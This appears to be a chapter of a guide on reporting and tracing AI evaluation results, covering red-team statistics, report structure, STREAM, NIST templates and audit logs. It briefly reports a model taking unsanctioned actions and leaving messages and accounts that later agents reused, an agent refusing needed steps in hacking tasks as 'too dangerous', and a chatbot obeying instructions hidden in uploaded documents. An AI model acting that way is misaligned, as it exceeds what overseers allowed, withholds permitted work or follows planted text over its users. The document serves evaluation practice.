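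The number of findings can't be read as a failure rate, because testers change their attacks as they learn. If a tester fails 149 times, learns from each reply and succeeds on the 150th attempt, that doesn't mean attacks work once in 150 tries. The final version might work half the time from then on, and the earlier ones might never work. Two red teams with different skills would also get different counts from the same chatbot, which is one reason Ofcom considers red-team results hard to compare.

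AISI's figures show how a count can mislead. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across seven models, but Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10. It took such actions in 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models together. The 21% is not a general failure rate for Mythos 5, because all the runs came from one evaluation with safeguards disabled, and some had faulty prompts. The runs also weren't independent, as one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI cautions that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

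A red-team search that finds nothing can still miss serious failures. Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 did not find misalignment as severe as the model later displayed. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. Running the existing tests more times might not have helped, because they did not cover those conditions.

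To estimate a success rate, the team has to define a population of attacks and sample from it. The supplier could combine 50 goals, 20 techniques and 3 languages to get 3,000 possible attacks, then try 300 chosen at random. If none succeeds, it can use the method in the metrics catalogue to conclude with 95% confidence that the average success rate across the 3,000 is below about 1%. If skilled testers choose the 300 attacks they think most promising, the supplier will probably find more failures but can't calculate that bound.

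The bound also applies only to the 3,000 attacks on the list. A criminal may use a technique that isn't on it, so the team still needs the exploratory part of its plan. If the exploration finds nothing, an honest report describes the effort, such as "four testers with access to the system prompt found no leak in 40 hours".

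## What an evaluation report must tell its readers

Finding RT-014 can influence the launch of the billing chatbot only if the person who decides hears about it. The evaluation report gives that person the finding, the test scores and the gaps in the testing in one place. Most of the report's readers took no part in the tests, and some will read only the first page, so the team should start with the decision and the results that bear on it, and leave the details of each procedure to the other three records.

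### The parts of a report

The electricity supplier's report might contain these entries, again with invented figures:

| Part | Entry for the billing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the chatbot to all household customers on 1 March |
| System under test | Model version, system prompt 14, account tool 2.4 and the launch filters; the billing questions ran on tool 2.3 |
| Methods | The registered test plan, metrics FACT-01 (version 2.0) and ASR-01 (version 1.1), playbook version 3 |
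| Results | 368 of 380 billing questions right, or 96.8% (95% interval: 95–98%; pass mark: 95%); no leaks in 300 varied attacks after the last fix (upper bound: 1%) |
| Deviations | The team dropped 20 of the 400 planned questions after seeing the results; with them, the score was 94%, a fail |
| Findings and fixes | RT-014 (leaked address) fixed and retested; RT-019 (obeys some hidden instructions) open |
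| Not tested | Energy use; copied text; help with weapons (developer's tests only) |
| Residual risk | RT-019, accepted by the head of security until 1 June |
| Expiry | Any change of model, prompt, tool or tariff structure, and 1 September at the latest |
| Sign-off | Lead tester, for the accuracy of the report; head of customer service, for the decision to launch |

The entry for the system under test shows that the billing score comes from a version customers will never use, because fixing RT-014 changed how the account tool looks up accounts. The fix probably didn't affect the chatbot's arithmetic, but the team could rerun 100 of the questions on the new version before anyone signs.

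The report should state the deviation beside the result it changed. The chatbot failed the test as planned and passed a corrected one, with the bottom of the interval right at the pass mark. A reader who sees only "96.8%, passed" will think it cleared its target comfortably. The head of customer service may still decide to launch, but should know about the failure and the narrow margin first.

The report has two signatures, one to vouch for the numbers and one to approve the launch. With only one, a tester who vouched for the numbers would also seem to approve a launch they may have opposed.

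NIST's 2025 outline for a testing standard has a short list of what readers need in order to interpret a report consistently. It expects the methods section to be longer than in other fields, with more discussion of choices, because AI systems and the objectives for them are so complex. The list has four topics, which the supplier could cover as follows:

- **What the team could and could not measure.** The team counted wrong answers, but before launch it could not measure how often customers act on them.
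- **How accurate, general and uncertain the results are.** Call-centre staff wrote the billing questions, so the score applies to the kinds of question that reach the call centre. Customers who never phone may ask about other things.
- **Which circumstances affected the results.** The tests ran in January, when bills are high and many customers ask why.
- **Why the team made its choices.** It asked 400 questions once each instead of 80 questions five times, because the launch decision depended on average accuracy.

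Teams tend to leave out the reasons for their choices because the reasons seem obvious at the time. A year later, an auditor can't tell whether the team chose single attempts for a good reason or because it ran out of money.

NIST also wants documentation to clarify how the results' applicability will change over time, and the report includes an expiry entry for this reason. When the expiry date arrives, somebody has to review the report even if nobody has noticed a change.

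### STREAM and the reporting of a single test

The head of customer service needs only a one-line result, but an outsider who wants to judge the test needs much more information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that information is for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers publish the results of such tests in model reports (also called model cards or system cards) and cite them as evidence about how dangerous a model is.

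The standard addresses chemistry and biology first because security and law enforcement bodies have long studied the misuse of these fields, and there is more agreement than in most areas about which AI capabilities would be alarming. It covers only benchmarks. Red teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task, are left out because readers of those evaluations need other details. Most of the criteria are not specific to chemistry and biology, and would apply equally well to a test of how a model answers billing questions.

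Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (3 criteria): what the test measures, which danger it relates to, what scores would be reassuring or worrying, and an example question
- test construction, grading and scoring (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed
- model elicitation (3): the version tested, the safeguards that were on, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers
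- model performance (3): typical and best scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- baseline performance (5): how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- results interpretation (5): the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each criterion has a minimum and a stricter requirement. A report scores half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting both. For example, if people graded the answers, the minimum is to state whether they largely agreed, and full credit requires a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Everything has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers may never look there.

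If a developer reports only that its model scored 47% on a test about laboratory work, readers can't tell whether to worry. The standard includes invented examples of better reporting. In one, the developer registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because science undergraduates scored 60% and multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of the ability and would lead to more testing. In another, the developer gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs (95% interval: 42.1–52.5%) and a best run of 68.8%.

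If both examples described the same test, the mean would be well below the threshold and the best run above it. A developer who published only the mean would omit the more worrying number.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also stress that STREAM rates only the reporting. A developer who thoroughly describes a very bad test gets full marks, but readers can tell from the description that the test is bad.

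### How three published reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied version 1 of STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so low scores don't mean the companies broke a promise. The researchers sent each company their assessment and considered its objections before finalizing the scores.

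Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (either people or a model may grade a test, for instance), so normally at most 23 apply to a test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on biological risks. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

The companies did well on different criteria. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals. A report that matched the best of the three on every criterion would have at least partly met 16 of the 23. All three reports lacked the other seven, including an example question, a full account of elicitation and the specific results that would have changed the report's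 conclusion.

The o3 report shows how one missing detail can mislead. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI could not have cited a recommendation that didn't exist yet, but it could have explained what its choice of format might hide, as it did for another test in the same report.

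In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Readers would probably find this result more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous model. Reed and colleagues disclose that their comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts had taken the harder version.

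The Opus 4 report includes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions require a model to recall facts or to plan, and those abilities carry very different risks.

Three reports on one subject are a small sample. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but they had chosen companies that were already relatively open. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or one with too little detail to score.

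### Gaps across 100,000 results

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at far more results in much less depth. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what should accompany a published score. They then built a tool that gathers public results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, and shows what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. (Those are the abstract's figures, with 10 interviews; the body of the paper has 101,955 results and 12 interviews.)

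The tool first identifies what each score refers to. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is a family of tests. This score is the accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, a benchmark in the collection run by the company Artificial Analysis. The tool stores the collection, benchmark, section and metric so that readers don't compare scores from different tests with the same name.

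It then computes four signals for readers:

- reproducibility, or whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available
- completeness, the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in for a benchmark
- provenance, meaning whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and any known risks of the benchmark
- comparability, which flags scores that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between reporters.

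The gaps are large, though each figure needs some care:

| Gap | Figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one | A developer may have published the setting somewhere the tool doesn't read |
| Thin documentation | The median benchmark is 10.7% complete | Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card to draw on |
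| One source | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark | The tool may not have found every report |
| Conflicting scores | 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) with scores from several organisations | The 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance |

The standard for reproducibility is low. Most tests need to report only the temperature and the maximum answer length to meet it, yet the temperature is missing from 93.9% of combinations. On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

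A completeness of 10.7% is three fields out of 28. Two-thirds of the benchmarks had no matching card, so the median benchmark had none. The figure therefore reflects how many cards were available as well as how diligent the benchmarks' creators were. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record and expect any platform using the same sources to have them. That seems fair, but a developer's own PDF may contain settings missing from those sources.

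The 51.9% applies only to the few cases where several organisations reported the same metric. Across all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one source, 7.2% showed such a difference. The 98.2% matters more to the electricity supplier because, if it chooses a language model by its published scores, it will usually have no second source to check them against. Scores that only the developer has reported are most common for agents, which is a problem if the chatbot will set up payment plans.

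Like any other metric, a completeness score can become a target, and a developer can fill in 28 fields without telling readers much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which organisations use disclosures or formal metrics to appear safe without improving safety. The paper's remedies include outside audits and disclosure duties aimed at real safety outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving no grades, rankings or pass marks.

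It isn't yet clear that any of these formats helps readers make better decisions. Some of the people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed liked the tool, and the team plans proper usability studies. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, acknowledges that its usefulness is unproven and recommends measuring both how well readers understand a report and how much effort it takes to produce. The supplier can easily check comprehension by giving a draft to two managers and asking them which tests the chatbot failed.

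### The internal report and its public version

The supplier will probably need two versions, a full report for its own decision and a shorter one for customers and journalists. NIST's draft AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, covers the public kind. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect internal documents to be more thorough, especially about trade secrets and personal information, and note that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. That is a good reason to tell the testers at the start that there will be a public version.

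The public version can leave out a lot, as long as the omissions don't change what a reader concludes. For example, "The chatbot answered 96.8% of questions correctly" is true, but it is misleading if that version doesn't mention the failed original test.

The draft has templates for documenting datasets and models. In the base template for models, the only required field is the one that identifies the model, and evaluation is optional. A more detailed default profile raises evaluation to "recommended" and divides it into these fields:

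| Field | Content | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Evaluation methodology | Methods and datasets; which steps people did and which were automated | Recommended |
| 6.2 Third-party evaluation | Who tested, what they covered and what access they had | Optional |
| 6.3 Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Overall and subgroup performance; red-team findings | Optional |
| 6.4 Performance limitations | Limits that the tests revealed | Recommended if users might not see them |
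| 6.5 Evaluation metrics and results | Scores for each intended use | Recommended |
| 6.6 Risk and impact analyses | Known vulnerabilities and risks, including residual risks | Recommended if the public record links harm to this model or similar ones |

A document can conform to the profile even if the developer leaves the recommended fields empty, so a model's documentation could conform without containing any test results. The draft allows for stricter versions. Anyone can write a profile that makes evaluation compulsory for medical models, for example, and a certification scheme can require whatever the profile recommends. This flexibility makes sense in a base template meant for every kind of model in every country.

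It makes less sense inside field 6.5, where scores are recommended but their uncertainty is optional. The draft already has a type of subfield that becomes compulsory once its parent field is filled in. NIST could use that here, so that developers could still omit scores but would have to give intervals for any they published. It would also be useful to add a field for deviations from a plan, since none of the evaluation fields is specifically for them.

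### Why the templates stop at the model

AI 300-1 also doesn't cover whole systems, which is a larger problem for the supplier. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out the system prompt, the account tool and the filters. The supplier chose or built these parts, and its tests were mostly about them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil society group, objected to this limit in its comments on an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to acknowledge that such documentation is important and commit to future work on it.

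NIST kept the limit in the July 2026 draft. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that a standard for them would have too little literature to build on. They also found no principled way to include some components, such as a filter on the model's answers, without including all of them. They leave systems to "future work", which partly meets CDT's request, and invite suggestions for a wider scope.

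CDT is right about the risks, since documentation of the model alone wouldn't have revealed the badly restricted account tool behind RT-014. NIST's worry about where to draw the line is reasonable for a formal standard, but it needn't stop anyone from documenting a particular system. The supplier knows exactly what is in its chatbot and can list it.

The limit causes trouble even for developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under NIST's definition these are the same model, although their results on a hacking test could differ greatly. A developer may add its own fields to the templates and would need to do so here.

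### What readers can do with recent system cards

To repeat a test, a reader needs the questions, the settings and access to the same system. Interpreting a result requires less, mainly knowing what the number counts and under what conditions. Developers' 2026 documents are more useful for interpreting results than for repeating tests.

One wrong setting in a report can prevent readers from reproducing a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, originally stated that Fable did best at the "max" effort setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high". A reader who had tried to reproduce the best result in the meantime would have used the wrong setting and perhaps concluded that the score was false. Anthropic also corrected figures in three sections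 where the name Mythos appeared instead of Fable. It listed each change in a dated changelog, so anyone who had relied on the first version could see what had changed.

Some readers couldn't have repeated the tests even with perfect instructions. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, reports that Mythos 5 was initially available only to selected partners. Everyone else could only interpret a Mythos score and, at best, compare it with an outside evaluator's.

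Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the launch page for a later model, gives a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. The page states that the model could use tools and that its safeguards were on, and it refers readers to the system card for the method. Knowing those two conditions helps readers interpret the score. It is not comparable with a score obtained without tools, and it may understate what the model knows if the safeguards blocked any of the biology questions. To repeat the test, a reader would also need to know which tools the model had, how much effort it used and how Anthropic graded the answers.

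The card for GPT-6 Astra raises a different difficulty, because the tests changed. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and put results for the new versions in an appendix. This is much better than silently replacing the old numbers, since a reader who compares Astra with a later model can check that both were tested on the same version. It can still be hard to work out what the tests count. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, repeats the claim that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors, but can only describe what the evaluations "appear to be".

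SecureBio, an outside evaluator, helped readers interpret its results when it reported on tests of an unreleased model using the Virology Capabilities Test and three other question sets. It stated which of two pre-release versions it had used, the reasoning setting, and the possible answer formats. It also corrected some comparisons for refusals, because two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the tests. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make the models look ignorant when they had declined to answer. Readers who care about misuse need the scores both with and without this correction, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals.

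### The case for withholding detail

Developers have three legitimate reasons to leave information out of an evaluation report. Details of a weapons test or a successful attack could help someone misuse the model. Publishing a test's questions can spoil it. The methods that get the best performance from a model may be valuable to competitors.

These reasons explain only some of the gaps. The human scores missing from the Gemini report were already public, so repeating them would have helped neither terrorists nor competitors. Publishing the number of questions or the confidence interval wouldn't help them either, and publishing the grader's error rate almost never would. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could make some improvements just by summarising a benchmark's original paper. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic didn't disclose the model's size, architecture, or training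 data and methods in the June 2026 release. None of STREAM's criteria requires a developer to reveal a model's architecture or training data, so a company can keep those secret and still report its tests well. The exception is contamination, because outsiders can't check whether secret training data included the test questions.

A developer with a reason to withhold its test questions can usually still publish some of the material. It can print one example question with the pathogen's name blacked out, which still shows how hard the test is. Publishing one example also carries little risk of contamination. The supplier could publish one of its 400 billing questions and then remove it from the set.

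How testers got the best performance out of a model is harder to disclose, because attackers may be able to use the account as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the full details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. STREAM then treats the criterion as met. This is sensible, but readers must then trust the independent party instead of the developer, and that party's contract may limit what it can reveal. Its statement is more useful if it confirms something specific, for example that it read all 33 private questions and that 20 of them require planning. A statement that the testing "followed best practice" would give readers almost nothing to judge.

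Tiered disclosure extends this idea to the whole report, with different readers seeing different amounts. Amironesei and Dunietz list open download, registration and tiered access as ways to distribute documents, and prefer whichever involves the fewest steps and approvals that the organisation's objectives allow. OpenAI already uses layers of length, with a short *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra that links to the full card. Layers of secrecy need more planning. The supplier's might look like this:

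| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | The decision, results with intervals, deviations that changed a result, untested risks, open weaknesses in general terms, and the expiry date |
| Model's developer and reseller | Also the findings that concern the model, with steps to reproduce them |
| Auditor or regulator | The full report, run records, working attacks and private test questions, under a duty of confidentiality |

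The tiers should come from one master document, because versions written from memory by different people will become inconsistent, and a journalist will eventually compare them. Each version should also mark its omissions and give the reason for each, so that readers can tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. Extra versions take work to maintain, as Amironesei and Dunietz warn, and a small company may manage only two.

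An unfixed weakness is the hardest thing to disclose. If the supplier publishes the details of RT-019, it tells fraudsters to hide instructions in uploaded bills. If it publishes nothing, customers will trust phone numbers from a chatbot that a planted document can manipulate. The public report could instead include something like this:

> We know of one unresolved weakness in how the chatbot handles uploaded documents. The chatbot can show only phone numbers on our approved list. Our head of security has accepted the remaining risk until 1 June, when we will publish an update.

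A skilled attacker might learn a little from this, but would probably have tried uploaded documents anyway.

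## How the records are linked, with one requirement followed from plan to report

A reader who doubts a number in an evaluation report should be able to trace it to the transcripts behind it. This requires each record to cite the exact entries it relies on in the other records. Without those links, an auditor has to guess which test run produced which score, even if all four records are excellent.

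Suppose a city's benefits office buys an assistant from a vendor to answer claimants' questions about their housing payments. The assistant can search the letters the office has sent. One requirement is that it not disclose one claimant's data to another, and the office wants evidence that it meets this requirement before opening it to everyone.

### The chain from risk to decision

The chain starts with the risk that one claimant learns another's address, income or bank details. The office turns the risk into a requirement. The requirement points to a version of a metric, which defines what counts as a disclosure, and to a test case or playbook procedure for trying to cause one. Each time the testers carry out the procedure, the software stores a run record. If they see a disclosure, they open a finding, which leads to a fix and then to a retest with its own run records. The report includes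 a claim based on those run records, and somebody uses that claim to make a decision.

Most organisations have most of these entries but few of the links between them. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation in software. The requirements are in a tender document or a ticket system, the tests are in the code repository, and if anyone matches the two, they do it by hand. The missing links cause little trouble while the people who ran the tests still work there and remember what they did.

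### Identifiers and the traceability matrix

Every entry needs an identifier, such as REQ-12, that nobody changes or reuses. If the office deletes REQ-12 and later gives the number to a different requirement, the claims in its old reports about REQ-12 will appear to be about the new requirement.

Individual test questions need identifiers too. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran fourteen tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, on three models and compared the results with the published ones question by question. They couldn't compare one test because the rows of its source data had changed order, so the same instructions selected different questions. A question's position in a file is therefore a poor identifier. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires each problem to keep the same number in every run so that its software can compare runs.

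A traceability matrix brings the identifiers together in a table, with a row for each requirement and a column for each later record. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page of the space agency's software engineering handbook, recommends creating the matrix at the start of a project, listing each requirement only once, and making one person responsible for keeping it up to date. It also suggests including the text of the requirement, which spares readers from looking up every number. Part of the office's matrix might look like this:

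| Requirement | Risk | Metric | Test | Latest run | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REQ-12: no disclosure of another claimant's data | RISK-07 | PRIV-02, version 1.3 | PB-05 | RUN-325 | CLM-04 |
| REQ-13: correct payment dates | RISK-02 | FACT-03, version 2.0 | TC-20 to TC-24 | RUN-318 | CLM-05 |
| REQ-14: replies in plain English | RISK-09 | | | | CLM-06 |

The empty cells show that the office is about to claim it has met the plain-English requirement without having tested for it. Real matrices are more complicated, because one requirement may need several tests and a single test may cover more than one requirement.

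### Versions, hashes and logs

An identifier can refer to something that changes, so a link also needs a version. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, whose published scores on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the software that ran the test. Pinning means fixing the exact version of everything that could affect a result, including the testing software.

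The office can't fully pin a model it rents, since it sees only the version name the vendor provides, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes. The vendor may also refuse to share its test logs. For such cases, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that the vendor publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, with the model version and a few other facts that aren't secret. The office could then check, without reading the vendor's data, that its records and the vendor's refer to the same model.

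A file hash shows whether a file has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. If the report includes the hash of a run record, an auditor can compute the hash again and compare the two.

An append-only log extends this protection to a whole sequence of entries. The software computes the hash of entry 41 from the content of entry 41 and the hash of entry 40. If someone later edits entry 40, its new hash won't match the copy stored in entry 41. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, made 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings to such logs, and the verification program detected all of them. Nakrani acknowledges that this follows from the design. The more useful result is that each entry takes about 22 microseconds, which is negligible when a model takes a second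 or more to reply.

However, someone who controls the storage can change an entry and then recompute every hash after it. A chain missing its latest entries also passes verification, although Ojewale and colleagues suggest that replaying the chain would reveal the loss. The office can address both problems by giving the latest hash to an outsider, for example by emailing it to its external auditor every evening. This also makes the timestamps more credible, because a computer's owner can set its clock to any date, but a hash that the auditor received on 9 March shows that the log existed by then.

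None of this protects against dishonest recording. If a tester runs a test on a personal laptop, dislikes the result and never logs it, the chain will still pass verification.

### Approvals and change control

Technical logs tend to leave out people's decisions. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a rule) and attestations (signed statements), each with a named owner and a reason, recorded in the same log as the test runs. An organisation can then enforce rules such as "no launch without an earlier approval", because a program can check the order of the entries.

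Change control is the procedure for changing anything the results depend on. Someone files a request, someone identifies the links it affects, and someone with authority approves it. Requirements need change control as much as software does. NASA's *SWE-071* requires project managers to keep test plans and procedures consistent with the requirements. If the benefits office tightened its limit on disclosures from 1% to 0.1% but forgot to update the plan, the requirement would still point to a test of 600 attempts, which is far too small to show a rate below 0.1%.

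### Checking the links in both directions

For the forward check, the auditor starts from the list of requirements and asks these questions about each one:

1. Does it come from a risk, a law or a contract?
2. Does it name a metric version and a test?
3. Did someone complete the test on the configuration the office intends to launch?
4. If the result missed the criterion, is there a finding, and does the finding lead to a retest or to an accepted risk?
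5. If there was no test, did someone with the authority to do so sign an exclusion, with a reason and a review date?

For the backward check, the auditor starts from each sentence in the report that states a result. The auditor finds the run records behind it, checks their hashes, recalculates the number from the stored grades, and confirms that the metric version and configuration match the ones in the claim. Finally, the auditor finds the requirement that the run was meant to test.

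The forward check finds omissions, while the backward check finds unsupported claims and tests that belong to no requirement, which NASA calls extra tests. An extra test may be harmless exploration, but it may also be the only sign that someone deleted a requirement after the system failed it.

The auditor should also read some transcripts, because a run can be perfectly linked and still measure the wrong thing. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed that in several cases the agent had refused to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". The scores therefore reflected the agent's willingness as well as its skill. A search for words such as "sorry" missed some refusals, because models refuse in many ways. Dubois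 and colleagues also removed incomplete runs before their analysis. A team that does this should state in the run record how many it removed and why.

Coverage is the share of items that pass these checks:

forward coverage = requirements with a completed test or a signed exclusion ÷ all requirements

backward coverage = claims that reach run records ÷ all claims about results

Suppose the office has 40 requirements. It has tested 31, signed exclusions for 5, and done nothing about 4, so its forward coverage is 36 out of 40, or 90%. If 22 of the report's 25 claims can be traced to run records, backward coverage is 88%.

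The office should state the number of exclusions separately, because a manager could reach 100% coverage by signing 40 of them. It should also name the four missing requirements, because the percentage is the same whether they concern font sizes or bank details. Failed tests count towards coverage, so a system can have full coverage and still perform very badly.

Links break in fairly predictable ways:

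| Broken link | Usual cause | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement with no completed test | The run crashed and nobody repeated it | Forward check |
| Test of a different configuration | Developers changed the prompt during testing | Compare the configuration in the run and the claim |
| Mixed metric versions | Someone redefined "disclosure" between two runs | Compare the version numbers |
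| Claim with no run | The figure came from a slide or the vendor's brochure | Backward check |
| Finding closed without a retest | A developer marked their own fix as done | Look for a fix with no later run |
| Missing or altered file | A new run overwrote an old log | Recalculate the hash |
| Lapsed exclusion | The review date passed unnoticed | Search the dates every month |

### The benefits office's requirement, record by record

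Under the office's plan, the system meets REQ-12 if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate is below 1%. The testers list thousands of possible attempts, and a program draws 600 of them independently and at random. Every claimant in the test system is invented. Two people read every reply, so the office doesn't have to correct for an automated grader's mistakes.

In the first round, 2 of the 600 attempts produce a disclosure, a rate of 0.33%. The assistant fails because the upper bound, calculated as in the metrics catalogue, is about 1.05%, which is above the 1% limit. The observed rate is only a third of the limit, but with 600 attempts the office can't rule out a true rate slightly above 1%.

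The manager might then suggest a few more attempts. Two disclosures in 628 attempts would have passed, so the office needs only 28 more without a disclosure, and the chance of that is about 91% if the true rate is 0.33%. The plan fixed the number of attempts at 600 to prevent this. If a team extends a test only after a narrow failure, it gives itself extra chances to pass, and the bound no longer has the 95% confidence the report would claim.

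So the office looks for the cause instead. In both cases the assistant had searched for a letter by surname and found one addressed to a different claimant with the same name. The vendor limits the search to the logged-in user's case number. The testers then repeat the two successful attempts 100 times each and see no disclosures. They also run 600 newly drawn attempts and again see none. The upper bound is now about 0.5%, and the assistant passes.

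These are the matching lines in the records:

| Record | Identifier | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | RISK-07 | A claimant learns another claimant's personal data |
| Requirement | REQ-12 | From RISK-07: the assistant must not disclose another claimant's data; upper one-sided 95% bound below 1% |
| Metrics catalogue | PRIV-02, version 1.3 | Attempts with any disclosure ÷ valid attempts |
| Playbook | PB-05, version 4 | Draw attempts at random; start a new session for each; two people read every reply |
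| Test plan | PLAN-03, approved 2 March | REQ-12: 600 attempts under PB-05, measured by PRIV-02; at most one disclosure to pass |
| Run record | RUN-311, 9 March | Configuration C-41; 600 attempts; 2 disclosures; bound 1.05%; fail |
| Finding | F-031 | From RUN-311, attempts 207 and 455: the search returns letters to people with the same surname |
| Fix | CHG-88, 13 March | For F-031: search limited to the logged-in claimant's case number; creates C-42 |
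| Retest of the fix | RUN-324, 16 March | C-42; attempts 207 and 455, 100 times each; no disclosures |
| Retest of the rate | RUN-325, 18 March | C-42; 600 fresh attempts; no disclosures; bound 0.5%; pass |
| Evaluation report | CLM-04 | "The assistant met REQ-12 on C-42, after failing it on C-41." From RUN-311 and RUN-325 |
| Decision | DEC-09, 25 March | The head of benefits opens the assistant to all claimants, on C-42 only, relying on CLM-04 |
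| Change | CHG-97, 4 May | The vendor replaces the model; creates C-43; CLM-04 expires |

The requirement is absolute, but the criterion allows a small rate because no number of attempts can show that something never happens. A single disclosure in 600 attempts would have met the criterion, but the office should still have opened a finding and fixed the cause. The claim includes the failed round because a team that retests often enough will eventually pass by luck.

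On 4 May the vendor replaces the model, and claimants move from configuration C-42 to C-43. The passing run behind CLM-04 used C-42, so it doesn't cover the new model, even though that model may well be better and the limit on the letter search is still in place. Forward coverage of C-43 is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%, because only the exclusions are left, and someone should check that those still apply.

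The office may not have to repeat every test. NASA points out that links between requirements and tests help a team work out what a change affects. Perhaps 9 of the 31 tested requirements concern parts that don't involve the model, such as the login page. If someone reviews those results and signs a statement that they carry over, coverage rises to 14 out of 40, or 35%. REQ-12 depends on how the model uses what it finds, so it needs another 600 attempts. Until those are done, the office could stay on the old model if the vendor still offers it, or switch off the letter search. The head of benefits could also sign a waiver for a few weeks, which would at least make clear who took the risk.

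### Why the office needs both kinds of retest

Repeating attempts 207 and 455 checks the fix, as the 100 repeats did for the electricity supplier's finding RT-014. But repeating these two attempts gives almost no information about the overall rate, because the office chose them for having succeeded and the vendor designed the fix with them in mind.

Rerunning all 600 original attempts has the same flaw, though it is easier to miss. If a developer blocked only the two surnames involved, the rerun would produce no disclosures, which would suggest an upper bound of 0.5% on the disclosure rate. But claimants with other common surnames would still receive one another's letters, so the true rate would hardly change. The bound is valid only for a random sample that the developers didn't use to make the fix.

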